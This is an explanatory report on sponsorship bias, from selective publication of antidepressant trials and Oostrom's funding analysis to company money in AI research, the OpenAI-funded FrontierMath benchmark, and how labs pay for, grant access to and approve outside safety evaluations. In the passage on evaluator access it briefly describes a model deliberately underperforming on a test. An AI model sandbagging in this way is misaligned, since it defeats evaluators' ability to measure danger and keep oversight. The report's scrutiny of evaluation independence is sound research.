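A company can also influence the evidence after a trial ends by publishing only some of the results. Outsiders usually can't measure this because they don't know what is missing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has the information they need. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application, state in advance how they will analyse it, and later submit the results and raw data.

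In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's files on antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. They covered 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that Turner and colleagues read as positive, and published only 3 as negative or questionable. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

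Unpublished trials and rewritten results contributed about equally to the gap. If journals had published the same 51 trials but reported each one as the FDA judged it, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials unpublished therefore raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, and rewriting results raised it from 73% to 94%.

In all 11 cases, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named in advance as the main one, and the published article highlighted a favorable result instead. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome, and two placed it below the favorable result.

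These choices also made the drugs look stronger. Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. It was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. All 12 drugs looked better in print, by 11% to 69%. The drugs still beat placebo in the complete data, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit.

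The study does not show whether companies failed to submit the disappointing trials or journals rejected them. It also has no comparison group of trials without company sponsorship, because companies ran all of the trials for their own applications. It therefore measures how much a selective record can mislead readers, but not how much of the selection came from commercial interest.

Selective publication has since declined. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, after journals had begun to require the registration of trials. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) appeared in print in line with the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same method. The journals still inflated the effect size, but by 0.05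 instead of 0.10.

### Conclusions that go further than the results

Researchers who publish every result of a trial can still choose how to summarize them. Cochrane's reviewers found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of independent studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If 90% of independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of sponsored studies would. This estimate comes from six papers, so it is much less certain than the estimate for results.

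The antipsychotic trials show how sponsorship can change results. Heres and colleagues found that some reports described the sponsor's successes in detail but put unfavourable results in a short sentence at the end, or left them out. One abstract gave full statistics for a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did better, but listed that drug's own side effects without statistics. Such wording matters because many doctors have time to read only the abstract. Some companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, which could make it look like several independent studies.

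Overstated conclusions also occur outside company research. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* examined heart-disease trials for "spin", meaning reporting or interpretation at odds with the results. It found spin in 14% of the trials whose main result was not statistically significant, and it cites other researchers who had found spin in 57% of abstracts. The figures differ so much partly because spin is a matter of judgment, and neither shows that sponsors cause it.

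Funders' involvement also varies from trial to trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks authors to state what the funder did as well as who it was. In one of its examples, the funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing. In another, the drug company Merck took part in all three, and some of the authors were Merck employees. Most of the studies that Cochrane pooled put both arrangements in the same category, so the effect may be larger than the average where the company is closely involved.

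### The same drugs under different sponsors

Drug companies' choices about which trials to fund could explain much of this evidence. They spend heavily on trials and know their products well, so they may fund trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if every one were fair. The Cochrane figures can't rule this out, because they compare groups of trials that may have tested different drugs.

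In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom found a way to separate the two explanations, using the fact that different funders often test the same pair of drugs. The drug company Wyeth, for instance, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove anything, so Oostrom collected 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

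In trials involving the manufacturer of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the manufacturer, 25% improved on the drug and 23% on placebo, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine is the difference between those advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo results removes the effect of anything that raises improvement rates equally in both groups, such as milder illness among the patients in one set of trials.

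To combine all the drugs, Oostrom estimated this equation:

y = α + β × Sponsor + γX + G + ε

Here y is how much better a drug did than the placebo, or than the weakest drug in the trial if there was no placebo. "Sponsor" is 1 if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had a tie to the trial and 0 if not. X covers the publication period and the rating scale, α is a constant and ε is random variation. The most important term is G, which gives each drug a separate baseline for each drug or placebo it was tested against, so the estimate of β comes only from comparing trials of the same drug against the same alternative.

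The estimated effect of sponsorship, β, was 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.27. That is 49% of the average advantage of a drug in these trials, which was 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant benefit, from a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best performer in its trial, from a base of 39%.

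### Do companies just back better drugs?

Oostrom confirms that companies test more effective drugs than governments and academics do. Companies also compare their drugs with weaker alternatives. Both practices make sponsored trials look better in a simple comparison, but only the second makes a drug look better than it is. The estimate of 0.17 excludes both effects because it compares each drug's results only with the same drug's results in other trials. The difference in drug quality therefore explains part of the gap between sponsored and other trials in the wider literature, but not Oostrom's result. Because the estimate leaves out any advantage from weaker alternatives, it does not capture the whole influence of sponsorship.

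In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was larger for pairs of drugs that had only industry-funded trials (0.25 standard deviations) than for pairs where at least one trial had no company sponsor (0.16). This is evidence against the objection that companies run better trials and so detect real benefits that smaller academic trials miss. If sponsored trials were simply more accurate, two competent companies testing the same pair should agree. The larger effect fits a commercial explanation, since rival companies want opposite results.

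The timing of trials could also bias the estimate. Companies tend to test a drug early, when chance favourable results may have helped it reach the market, and later trials may show results closer to the true effect. Adjusting for years since approval reduced the estimate to 0.14, and restricting the data to trials after approval gave a similar figure.

Oostrom's method can't remove every difference between trials, because sponsors weren't assigned at random. The estimate barely changed when Oostrom accounted for trial length, starting dose, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and drop-out rate. But trials could still differ in how willing patients were to keep taking the drug and how closely they were medically supervised, which the data do not include. For antipsychotics alone, the estimated effect was 0.09 and not statistically significant. When Oostrom gave large trials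 more weight than small ones, the overall estimate fell to 0.10.

Most of the effect of sponsorship seems to come from trials that go unpublished. When a sponsored drug did one standard deviation better, its trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs the increase was 3 points, which could be chance. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether journals were rejecting disappointing results or sponsors were not submitting them. The difference between sponsored and unsponsored drugs suggests that journals were not the only cause, since a journal that disliked disappointing results should have rejected them regardless of who paid for the trial.

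Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and adding them reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more were probably missing, since only 23% of a group of 163 registered antidepressant trials had results in the data. If the full set of trials was four times as large as the one Oostrom had, and the missing trials resembled the 77, selective publication would explain about 90% of the effect. This estimate is rough, with wide margins of error, but it suggests that published trials can be misleading as a group even if each is an honest account of what happened to its patients.

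Heres and colleagues suspected that doses and patient selection skewed results, whereas Oostrom found little sign that measurable features of design mattered. Both could be right, because Heres and colleagues studied antipsychotics, for which Oostrom had less data, and some of the features they worried about, such as how quickly doctors raised the dose, are not in Oostrom's dataset. Oostrom's estimate of how much design contributes is also very imprecise, ranging up to 45% of the sponsorship effect. Still, the evidence for non-publication is stronger than the evidence for manipulated doses, which rests more on plausibility than on measurement.

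### Where the gap is smaller

Antidepressant trials may be unusually prone to bias because a psychiatrist scores each patient on a rating scale, which leaves more room for interpretation than a laboratory test does. The evidence for a sponsorship effect is weaker in heart disease, where many trials count deaths or heart attacks. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions* found no link between company funding and the size of a treatment's benefit in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of those trials lacked company funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a link.

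*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* compared how much treatments improved patients' odds of a good outcome in commercially and non-profit funded trials across several fields. In cancer trials, the odds ratio was 1.89 with commercial funding and 1.13 with non-profit funding, where 1 means no benefit. In cardiovascular trials, the ratios were 1.83 and 1.56, a difference that chance could explain. Trials of devices and procedures showed no difference by funder. Cochrane's reviewers, by contrast, had found devices and drugs equally affected, but only four papers let them make that comparison. In all these comparisons, companies and charities may have been testing different treatments, a problem that Oostrom avoided.

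Recent studies have looked for sponsorship bias in narrower areas. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025) examined a software-based treatment for insomnia. *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026) studied pain relief after wisdom teeth are removed, and *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) looked at 178 trials in hand surgery. Studies of this size can test whether the pattern extends to a particular treatment, but they can't replace an estimate based on more than 8,000 trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, still relies on the Cochrane ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions. It adds that trials without industry funding can be biased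 too.

### Applying the evidence to AI models

Sponsored drug trials were generally careful, but they still favoured the sponsor more often than other trials did. This weakens a common defence of AI safety evaluations, that the lab's tests were careful and its data genuine, even when both claims are true. A good method protects against some errors, but readers cannot tell from it which tests a lab decided not to run or how it chose the test conditions.

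Several of the choices in a drug trial have close equivalents in AI testing. Dose resembles the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail at a task it could complete with twenty attempts and a web browser, much as a drug may fail at too low a dose. The choice of comparison also matters, as it does when a trial tests one drug against another. If testers measure how much a model helps a novice plan an attack compared with a search engine, a better search engine will make the model look less dangerous. Testers can defend a range of choices about both effort and comparison, and a commercial tie could influence which they pick.

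Selective publication would have different effects in AI than in medicine, because a lab sees all its own results. Unpublished medical trials mislead doctors and patients, who see only what is in print. Unpublished AI tests would mislead customers, governments and outside researchers, but not the managers who decide on a release. If commercial ties bias that decision, they must do so through the choice of tests and the interpretation of the results, and the medical evidence for those two kinds of bias is less firm.

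Drug companies and AI labs also want different results from their tests. A company trying to prove that a drug works has a reason to run a large, sensitive trial, because a weak one will probably find nothing. A lab trying to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability benefits from finding nothing, so a weak test serves its commercial interest. The closest medical parallel is therefore research on side effects, where the sponsor also benefits from finding nothing. For side effects, Cochrane's reviewers had only four papers and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference. The well-measured figures of 1.27 and 0.17 concern whether treatments work, and there is no sound way to convert them into an estimate for AI safety tests.

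AI also lacks the conditions that made the medical research possible. Turner and colleagues could count missing trials because a regulator held a list of trials and the outcomes that companies had promised to measure. No regulator holds a comparable list of every safety test that AI labs plan and run. Oostrom could combine hundreds of trials because psychiatrists have used similar rating scales for decades, and 85% of the antidepressant data came from a single scale. AI tests go out of date as models improve, and two labs may measure the same danger in different ways.

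Detecting a similar effect in AI evaluations would also require many comparable studies. Suppose independent evaluators reached a reassuring verdict 50% of the time and evaluators paid by labs did so 63.5% of the time, the same gap as in the Cochrane example. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 210 evaluations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need some agreement about what counts as a reassuring verdict. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of research on language-processing software, illustrates the difficulty. It counts the papers with authors from industry but does not measure whether those papers reached more favourable results.

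Oostrom's approach could still work on a small scale. A lab and an outside evaluator could run the same test on the same version of a model, each deciding how much effort to put into it, and publish both scores. A difference in scores could not then come from the lab having built a safer model. A few such pairs would prove no more than the three independent trials of Effexor did, but researchers could pool the results as more accumulated. The comparison would be most informative if the outside evaluator did not depend on the lab for income.

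## Company money in AI research and benchmarks

Medical researchers have measured a sponsorship effect, but AI researchers have only begun to measure how widespread company money is in their own field. Four papers from 2025 cover authors' employers, acknowledged funding, the choice of safety topics and the disclosure of ties. None measures whether company money biases the results of safety research. In the best-documented case, OpenAI funded a mathematics test and the tie stayed hidden for too long, but nobody has shown that it changed a score.

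### How much AI research has company ties

Bosten and Kleinberg collected the papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for language-processing research, had published since 2000, and classified each author's employer as a company or another type of institution. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below 25% between 2002 and 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. About 90% of the papers with a company author also had one from another type of institution.

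Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, whatever the paper is about. They count an engineer's paper on Finnish grammar the same as one on the safety of the employer's chatbot, but don't count a professor who has a company grant and no company job. They take no position on whether the conflicts do harm. They propose only that authors include a conflict-of-interest statement when they submit a paper, which the association did not require.

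*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged company funding, 51% acknowledged only public or charitable funding, and the rest named no funder. In language processing, 11% acknowledged company funding, although Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 25% to 36% of that field's papers in the same years. The two studies cover different conferences, but most of the gap is probably because one counts funding and the other counts authorship. Both are also likely to miss free computing and early access to models, which researchers may not think to acknowledge.

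Company-funded papers tend to receive more citations. Their median was 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding. However, their method set a lower threshold for the smaller group, so company-funded papers needed 570 citations to qualify and papers with other funding needed 893. The medians don't depend on these thresholds, but citations measure attention rather than quality or bias, and some go to widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

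The same paper describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, because company-funded papers cite one another about 2 percentage points more than average. This is weak evidence of insularity, since the gap was even larger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded papers.

### Which safety topics companies study

Companies could also influence safety research by not studying certain questions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with papers from six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people are using a model. The table gives some of their counts, which divide credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. The percentages are shares of each group's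 generative AI papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All eight topics searched | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but their figures show that universities hardly do better. Overall, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The two groups differ most clearly in their choice of topics. As a share of their papers, companies published less about medicine and misinformation and twice as much about invented facts and coding errors, which paying customers notice. Commercial motives could explain this pattern, but some of the counts are tiny,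 and the data leave out the tests that labs report in system cards.

Companies concentrated on training models to behave well and on testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that the greatest danger is a future model acting on its own. A count of papers can't separate the two motives or show whether the companies' papers were accurate.

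### The comparison with tobacco

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. They asked readers to imagine a 2019 health policy conference where tobacco companies paid for the event and for many of the speakers, an allusion to the AI conference NeurIPS. They also reported that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one.

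Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell see a risk of the same in AI (*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). They point to a 2024 article urging "evidence-based" AI policy that omitted the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

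The tobacco comparison has real weaknesses. Researchers found that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla's figures on professors show only that the ties exist. Those ties also vary widely in relevance. A professor with a Google grant for faster image processing, for example, has little reason to play down the dangers of chatbots.

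AI labs also publicize some of the worst risks of their products, whereas tobacco companies tried to hide the risks of theirs. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a tactic that could explain this openness as self-interest. A company may pay for sound research that draws attention away from its product, as Coca-Cola did with studies of exercise and obesity. Similarly, a lab's interest in distant catastrophes could distract people from present harms. But if both silence and openness about risk count as signs of bias, no behaviour by a lab could count as evidence against it.

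A more persuasive idea in the same paper is "industrial selection". Honest researchers disagree about methods, and a company can fund the ones whose methods tend to suit it. Those researchers then publish more and rise to senior positions, so the field shifts toward their methods even though nobody has changed their mind. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would detect a change in a person's judgment but miss industrial selection.

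Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' evidence comes from social media. In one study they cite, Meta researchers tested whether the company's platform improved well-being and accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. A later study by Meta and academics examined the 2020 US election and found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant. The corrected value would still have met the 0.1 threshold Meta had used when testing for benefits. However, such corrections are normal practice, and two studies picked to make a point don't establish a pattern.

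Bak-Coleman and colleagues also report figures suggesting that some researchers don't disclose company funding. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap doesn't measure how many recipients concealed their funding, because one figure counts people and the other counts papers. Some authors also disclosed company funding and then declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame the field's lax habits rather than deliberate deceit.

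### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A lab that can see the questions and answers beforehand has an advantage. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI paid dozens of mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but its developers faced problems that could arise with any test a lab pays for.

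OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, which it requested before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI said that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini were scoring below 2% at the time.

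Many of the mathematicians still didn't know who had paid for their work. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to stop the questions leaking, such as not discussing problems by email. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors who was paying.

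Epoch gave two slightly different explanations. Besiroglu wrote that the contract stopped Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems. Epoch's later statement said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name and the details of its access. In that case, Epoch could have warned every contributor in general terms but failed to do so.

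OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Commenters on the post pointed out that a lab can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for instance by testing many experimental versions of a model and developing the best scorers. Besiroglu cited the held-back problems as a safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that this set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score.

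When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the benchmark had changed since, so the difference does not prove that the first score was inflated. Epoch did, however, publish an unflattering result for a model made by its funder, OpenAI.

Epoch AI later checked this more directly by comparing OpenAI's scores on problems whose solutions the company had with its scores on problems whose solutions it lacked. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives those for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.

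| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had gained much from its access, its models should have done better on the problems in the first column than on the held-back ones. In Tier 4 they did worse, perhaps because the held-back problems were easier. In Tiers 1–3 GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better, which Epoch found was not statistically significant. With so few held-back problems, though, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 5 points worse to 25 points better, so a sizeable advantage remains possible. Epoch could allow for difficulty by running rival labs' models on both sets. If they showed the same differences, OpenAI's access would not be the cause. Epoch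 AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a major correction in June 2026, after these scores were produced, that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

After the complaint, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about company funding and data access before they begin work, and to disclose both publicly. It now notes OpenAI's funding and access on the benchmark's page. On its funding page, Epoch lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and says it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks. It gives the size of its grants there, but not of its company contracts.

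Epoch also changed the ownership terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch alone owns it and sells the answer-checking programs to any buyer, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. By July 2026 only OpenAI had bought them. OpenAI still advertises its results on the original benchmark, and it announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

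### What company money makes possible

FrontierMath might not exist in its present form without OpenAI. Epoch had approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, and one forum commenter estimated the benchmark's cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. Companies can also provide access that other funders can't, as when OpenAI let Epoch test GPT-5.4 before its release.

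Even critics of company funding accept part of this argument. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to separate universities from industry completely, because joint projects give academics data they could not otherwise get. Strauss and colleagues note that labs hold nearly all the records of how people use their models and how those models fail. Some safety questions therefore can't realistically be studied without a company's help.

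That is a strong case for company support, but it does little to justify the terms that often come with it. The mathematicians mostly complained about the secrecy and OpenAI's privileged access. Epoch could in principle have taken the money without agreeing to either, as Besiroglu's apology implies.

### How to test for bias directly

To find out whether payment changes safety results, researchers would need teams paid by the lab and teams paid independently to evaluate the same models. For each model and each danger, they could recruit two teams with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which one the lab pays, while an independent fund pays the other the same amount. Both teams would get the same model version, access and time. They would choose their own prompts, tools and stopping point, since bias could enter through those choices, but they would register their plans in advance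 and publish whatever they found. Reviewers who did not know who had paid would then judge whether each report was reassuring.

For a fair comparison, funded and unfunded teams must have the same access to the model. Otherwise, an unfunded team that could use only the public version might miss a danger that a funded team found, and the lab's money would appear to make evaluators stricter.

The analysis depends on the pairs of teams that disagree. If the funded team alone is reassuring in b pairs, and the unfunded team alone in c pairs, out of n pairs in total, then

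effect of funding = (b − c) / n

Suppose 100 pairs each contain a funded team and an unfunded team, and the two teams agree in 70 pairs. Only the funded team is reassuring in 22 pairs, and only the unfunded team is in the other 8. The effect of funding is (22 − 8) / 100, or 14 percentage points. If funding made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Matching also reduces the number of evaluations needed. Detecting a rise in reassuring verdicts from 50% to 63.5% would take about 210 separate evaluations of each kind, but only about 127 pairs if the two teams disagreed 30% of the time. Each model could provide several pairs, one for each danger, although results from the same model would not be fully independent. Labs would still have to cooperate, because only they can give outsiders early access.

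If the teams reached different conclusions, researchers still would not know which was right. The independent fund might also be biased, since a funder worried about AI could attract alarming reports much as a lab could attract reassuring ones. Researchers could address this by including some models they had secretly trained to have a dangerous ability, so that they knew the correct answer for those models.

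A coin toss would also remove the lab's power to choose its evaluators, and a single payment would not give them much hope of repeat business. The experiment could therefore show no effect even if ordinary commercial relationships cause bias. Adding a third group of teams, which the lab picked itself and could hire again, would help measure those influences.

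## Safety evaluators chosen and paid by the labs

A lab usually decides which outside evaluators to invite, offers to pay them, controls what they can see and often must approve what they publish. One evaluator has described how its relationships with the labs affected its work, and economists have studied similar dependence among bond raters and financial auditors.

### How a lab arranges an outside test

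The lab first decides whether to involve outsiders. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises outside testing of its safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and good testers are available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 25% for replication by third parties because OpenAI did not explicitly commit to letting anyone repeat its tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, likewise says its members use third-party assessment "where appropriate".

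OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. One is independent evaluation, in which an organisation applies its own methods to an unreleased model. For GPT-5, outsiders tested the model's ability to hack, deceive, plan laboratory experiments and work alone for long periods. Another is expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in surveys about how much it would help a novice.

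The third kind, methodology review, leaves the testing to the lab. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI argues that few outsiders could have run such a large experiment themselves. That is probably true, but a reviewer who works from the lab's data can't easily discover what the lab didn't try.

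The lab also decides how much the evaluator sees. By default, OpenAI provides models meant for the public, and it grants deeper access when it considers this necessary. Some testers of GPT-5 received versions without the usual safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This access can change the result, because a model that deliberately underperforms on a test may look incompetent to someone who sees only its answers.

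OpenAI doesn't promise evaluators a minimum amount of time. For comparison, the evaluator METR took four weeks, from February 16 to March 16, 2026, to assess how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. It examined the companies' most capable internal models, not necessarily the ones they were about to release. An assessment that isn't tied to a launch puts less time pressure on the evaluator, because no release depends on its report.

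*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that labs grant non-public access mostly through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a limited check that relies heavily on what the company provides to an audit thorough enough to rule out serious deception. It judges that the best current practice reaches only the first level and that the top two are not yet feasible. Many of its authors work for organisations that test AI models or provide assurance, so they too have an interest in more auditing, but the contract terms OpenAI has published support the paper's description of how labs deal with assessors.

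### Who approves publication

OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with evaluators in November 2025. One clause lets an evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors, but the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing.

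The definition of confidential information makes this approval hard to avoid. It covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish, and any work the evaluator produced with that model. It also covers individual versions of a model, so a finding about an early version, or about one without safeguards, could stay confidential after the public version comes out. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator that thought its contract too restrictive would need permission to show it to anyone.

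Another, more permissive excerpt lets researchers publish results from publicly available versions without approval, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years. OpenAI also points to reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5. These reports show that OpenAI does approve publication, but outsiders can't see what it asked evaluators to change.

METR obtained better terms for its 2026 assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, each company could decide which of its non-public information appeared, and could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of that information. Readers therefore can't tell whether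 a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that companies removed interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Some redactions are necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, publicises an article by its Canadian counterpart, which it says argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. But a lab can cite security as the reason for removing a passage that is merely embarrassing.

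A group of evaluators has tried to set common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparent methods and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help people create biological weapons, helped to write it. SecureBio applies the standard as follows:

- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
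- It states which versions of the model it could use, and says so if its access was inadequate.
- It discloses whether the lab paid, and never accepts payment that depends on the results.
- Labs can identify confidential business information for removal, but can't remove a result because it is unfavourable.
- It says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These rules are hard to reconcile with the approval clause that OpenAI published in 2025. SecureBio has since tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and it published its own report on GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have relaxed its terms by then, or it may have approved the report. Outsiders can't check AEF-1's promises without seeing the contracts. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which assessed twelve evaluation projects against AEF-1, relied only on public evidence of their independence.

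Control over an evaluator's notes can matter as much as control over the final report. A lab may require evaluators to work on its computers and restrict how they copy, store or keep their notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside a lab, accepts such security measures but warns that too much control could undermine the assessment's independence or credibility. An evaluator who had to delete the evidence for a finding would struggle to defend that finding if the lab later disputed it.

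### Different funding rules

Evaluators disagree about whether to take the labs' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, but some decline. The company says payment never depends on the results.

| Evaluator | Rule on money from labs | Other funding | What it still needs from labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts no payments from AI companies and no donations from frontier-lab employees | Donations and a small European Union contract | Access to models and internal information, free use of models |
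| Apollo Research | Asks for a market-rate fee, never tied to the outcome | Philanthropic grants | Fees and access |
| SecureBio | Asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing in other cases | Not stated in its assessment rules | Access, and sometimes costs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Needs no fees, as part of the British government | Public money | Access |

METR has the strictest published funding rule of the three nonprofit and private evaluators, and has tightened it. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote as METR's head that it would accept donations from lab employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It still uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the labs' models) for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI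 counts free use of its models as compensation, so by OpenAI's definition the labs do compensate METR. Barnes acknowledged that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives.

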